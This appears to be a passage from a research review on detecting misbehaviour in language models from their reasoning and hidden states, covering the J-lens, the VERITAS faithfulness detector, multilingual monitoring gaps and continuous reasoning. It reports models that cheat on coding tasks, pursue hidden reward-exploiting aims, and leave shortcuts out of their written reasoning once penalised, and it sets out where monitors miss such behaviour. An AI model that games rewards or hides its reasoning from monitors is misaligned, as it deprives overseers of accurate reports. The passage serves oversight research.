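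The word "fake" refers to the test scenario in the first case, someone else's search results in the second and the model's own fabrication in the third. Only the third is misconduct. A list of words doesn't show what is fake or who faked it, so a monitor has to combine the reading with the surrounding text. Case studies also can't show how often the same words appear in harmless sessions.

Two experiments with deliberately misaligned models do have comparison groups. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared as it began to answer, but almost never in a normal model. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating but before it was rewarded for cheating, so some of the signal may reflect what it had read. The second model had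 a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the systems that score its answers. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither.

Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for flagging transcripts but don't claim it is sufficient. A model might carry out a well-practised bad behaviour without activating any of the concepts the lens detects, just as Sonnet 4.5 kept writing Spanish after they replaced its internal word for the language with another.

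### Detecting unfaithful traces from hidden states

An auditor has to interpret the J-lens's words one session at a time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* with a method called VERITAS, released in October. They first compared the paths of the hidden states and the written words, both expressed in J-lens directions. The two paths were more alike in faithful traces than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end.

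The detector uses only the hidden states. It divides each trace into five stages and, at each layer, averages the states at the ends of sentences and clauses. During training, it compares faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question and finds the J-lens words that best match the difference. For faithful traces, these include "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then evaluates a new trace based on where these words are active, how strongly, and how the pattern changes.

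The test used five datasets with labelled traces. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unfaithful traces that a method flags and the share of faithful traces that it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | With Qwen3-4B | With Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A small model judges the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
| Tracking the answer's probability | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.637 | 0.644 |
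| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

VERITAS is clearly better than the other methods in this test, but not accurate enough to serve as an alarm by itself. Suppose 20 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful and a detector correctly classifies 75 per cent of each kind. It catches 15 of the 20 but also flags 245 faithful traces, so only about 6 per cent of its alarms are correct. The text judges were weak models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might narrow the gap.

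Most of the traces came from other models. Wang and colleagues ran them through Qwen and Llama and recorded those models' hidden states. These states can reveal patterns in the text, but they can't show what the model that produced the trace computed and left out. In the security study by Li, Ma and colleagues, probes on hidden states did no better than classifiers trained on the text alone. The probes also had no greater advantage when a model reread its own reasoning than when it read another model's. VERITAS would therefore need a comparison with a trained text classifier to show how much the hidden states add.

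### English readouts for other languages

The audits and the VERITAS benchmarks use English material. If a model planned the same deception while working in French, a watch list of English words such as "fake" and "secretly" might still catch it. Claude's middle layers showed "big" before a Chinese answer, and we expect "fake" to appear in the same way if the concept lies near the English word.

The watch list would be less reliable for other models. LLM-jp's middle layers often favour Japanese, and Qwen models show a lot of Chinese. Even in the English session with the invented search results, the Chinese character for "fake" appeared among Opus 4.5's readings. A multilingual watch list would be an easy improvement, but many Russian or Swahili words aren't single tokens, so the lens could show only fragments of them.

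A readout can also use the right English word and still hide a difference between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a direction that points towards the assistant persona in Qwen3-32B's hidden states, separately for each of 31 languages. They took the model's average hidden state when it answered as itself and subtracted its average when it played roles such as an angel or a hacker.

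If the model had one assistant persona for all languages, these directions should nearly coincide. Two separate runs in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969, where 1 means the same direction. Similarity to English was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili, and it generally rose with the amount of web text in a language. Two Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886, so noise can't explain much of the gap. A standard correction for noise in both languages,

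$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.886 \times 0.969}} \approx 0.41,$$

barely changes the result. Translation may contribute, because no native speakers checked the prompts.

When the researchers described these directions with the J-lens, the first word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages. The English labels correctly indicate that the directions relate to assistance, but they make the directions look more alike than they are.

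A monitor that uses the English direction to measure how far a model has moved away from its assistant persona can underestimate the shift in other languages. A shift of 10 units along the Swahili direction registers as only 3.8 units along the English one. One existing safeguard pushes the model back whenever it falls below a set minimum along the English direction. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state was already below that minimum, so an alarm at that level could go off during ordinary conversations.

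The English direction is still useful in other languages. Yoo and colleagues tested prompts in nine of them that ask the model to play a harmful character. Pushing the model towards the assistant persona lowered the rate of harmful help from 51 to 23 per cent at the strongest setting, and each language's own direction did only slightly better than the English one. An English tool may therefore change behaviour in other languages even if its alarm threshold does not transfer to them at all.

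### What training does to the text

A developer who sees a model discuss cheating in its reasoning might want to train it not to. Google found out by accident what this can do. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the start of the run with the end:

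| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the features that suggest them, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the text left out rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A careful reader could still have caught most of the shortcuts, but not by looking for the usual words.

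In a similar run without access to the reasoning, talk about cheating stayed about the same, so the penalty on the text probably caused the decline. A related concern is that Gemini models generally have more control over the content of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do (Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that largely restored monitorability in models that had lost some of it, for example because earlier training had pressured them to satisfy a monitor. In undamaged models, the method made both text monitors and probes on hidden states better at predicting behavior on three benchmarks. The improvement in the probes is encouraging because merely learning to write text that satisfies monitors would not obviously make a model easier to predict from its hidden states.

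The language-consistency reward that DeepSeek used for R1 is another form of pressure on the text. It rewards only the choice of language, so it may be harmless. But a model that has to reason in a language it knows poorly might write down less of what it computes. DeepSeek measured accuracy and consistency, which don't show whether the traces became less complete. A user who can't read English could still be better off with a somewhat less complete trace in their own language.

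### Reasoning without text

Some models produce no written reasoning to monitor. In continuous reasoning, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of generating a token after each step.

This could suit multilingual models, since they wouldn't have to find a word in the right language at each step. Bashir, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to reason in six continuous steps. A version that wrote its reasoning out used about 176 tokens on school maths and 299 on common-sense questions. These are the maths results for two of the five languages:

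| Test language and training | Written reasoning | Continuous reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.2% | 47.9% |
| Urdu, with Urdu in the training | 30.9% | 35.0% |
| Urdu, without Urdu in the training | 6.8% | 12.3% |

Bashir and colleagues take the gains in Urdu as evidence that continuous reasoning is less tied to any one language. The last row may not support this. Without training in Urdu, the written traces averaged 503 tokens, and the setup limited sequences to 512, so many traces were probably cut off before reaching an answer. With training in Urdu, they averaged 199 tokens, and continuous reasoning still scored 4 points higher.

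The researchers haven't yet examined the continuous steps themselves, which may still involve language. Each step starts from the last layer's state, and in Llama-2 the last layers turn a concept into a word of the output language.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much harder monitoring is without written reasoning. They trained small models to use hints that gave the correct answer, then asked monitors to detect when a hint had changed the answer. On maths, written reasoning made this fairly easy. For example, if a trace in the boat problem arrives at 40 and the model answers 32, the 32 must have come from somewhere other than the trace. A monitor can't make this comparison with continuous reasoning, because there is no written sum to check against the answer.

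Common-sense questions were harder to monitor from the text, because a model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer. A probe on the hidden states at the answer was the most consistent method for both maths and common-sense questions, and it worked for both written and continuous reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues also translated the continuous steps into words and trained monitors on the result. These monitors made up for the missing text on maths questions but not on common-sense questions.

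Some oversight can therefore remain even if the text is lost, at least for models with 1 billion parameters and a behaviour that researchers can label. Researchers trained the probes on examples where they knew what the model would have answered without the hint. Such labels are rarely available for real misconduct, and they would be even harder to collect in Urdu. A probe trained on English examples might work in other languages, but the differences between assistant personas are a good reason to test it in each language first.
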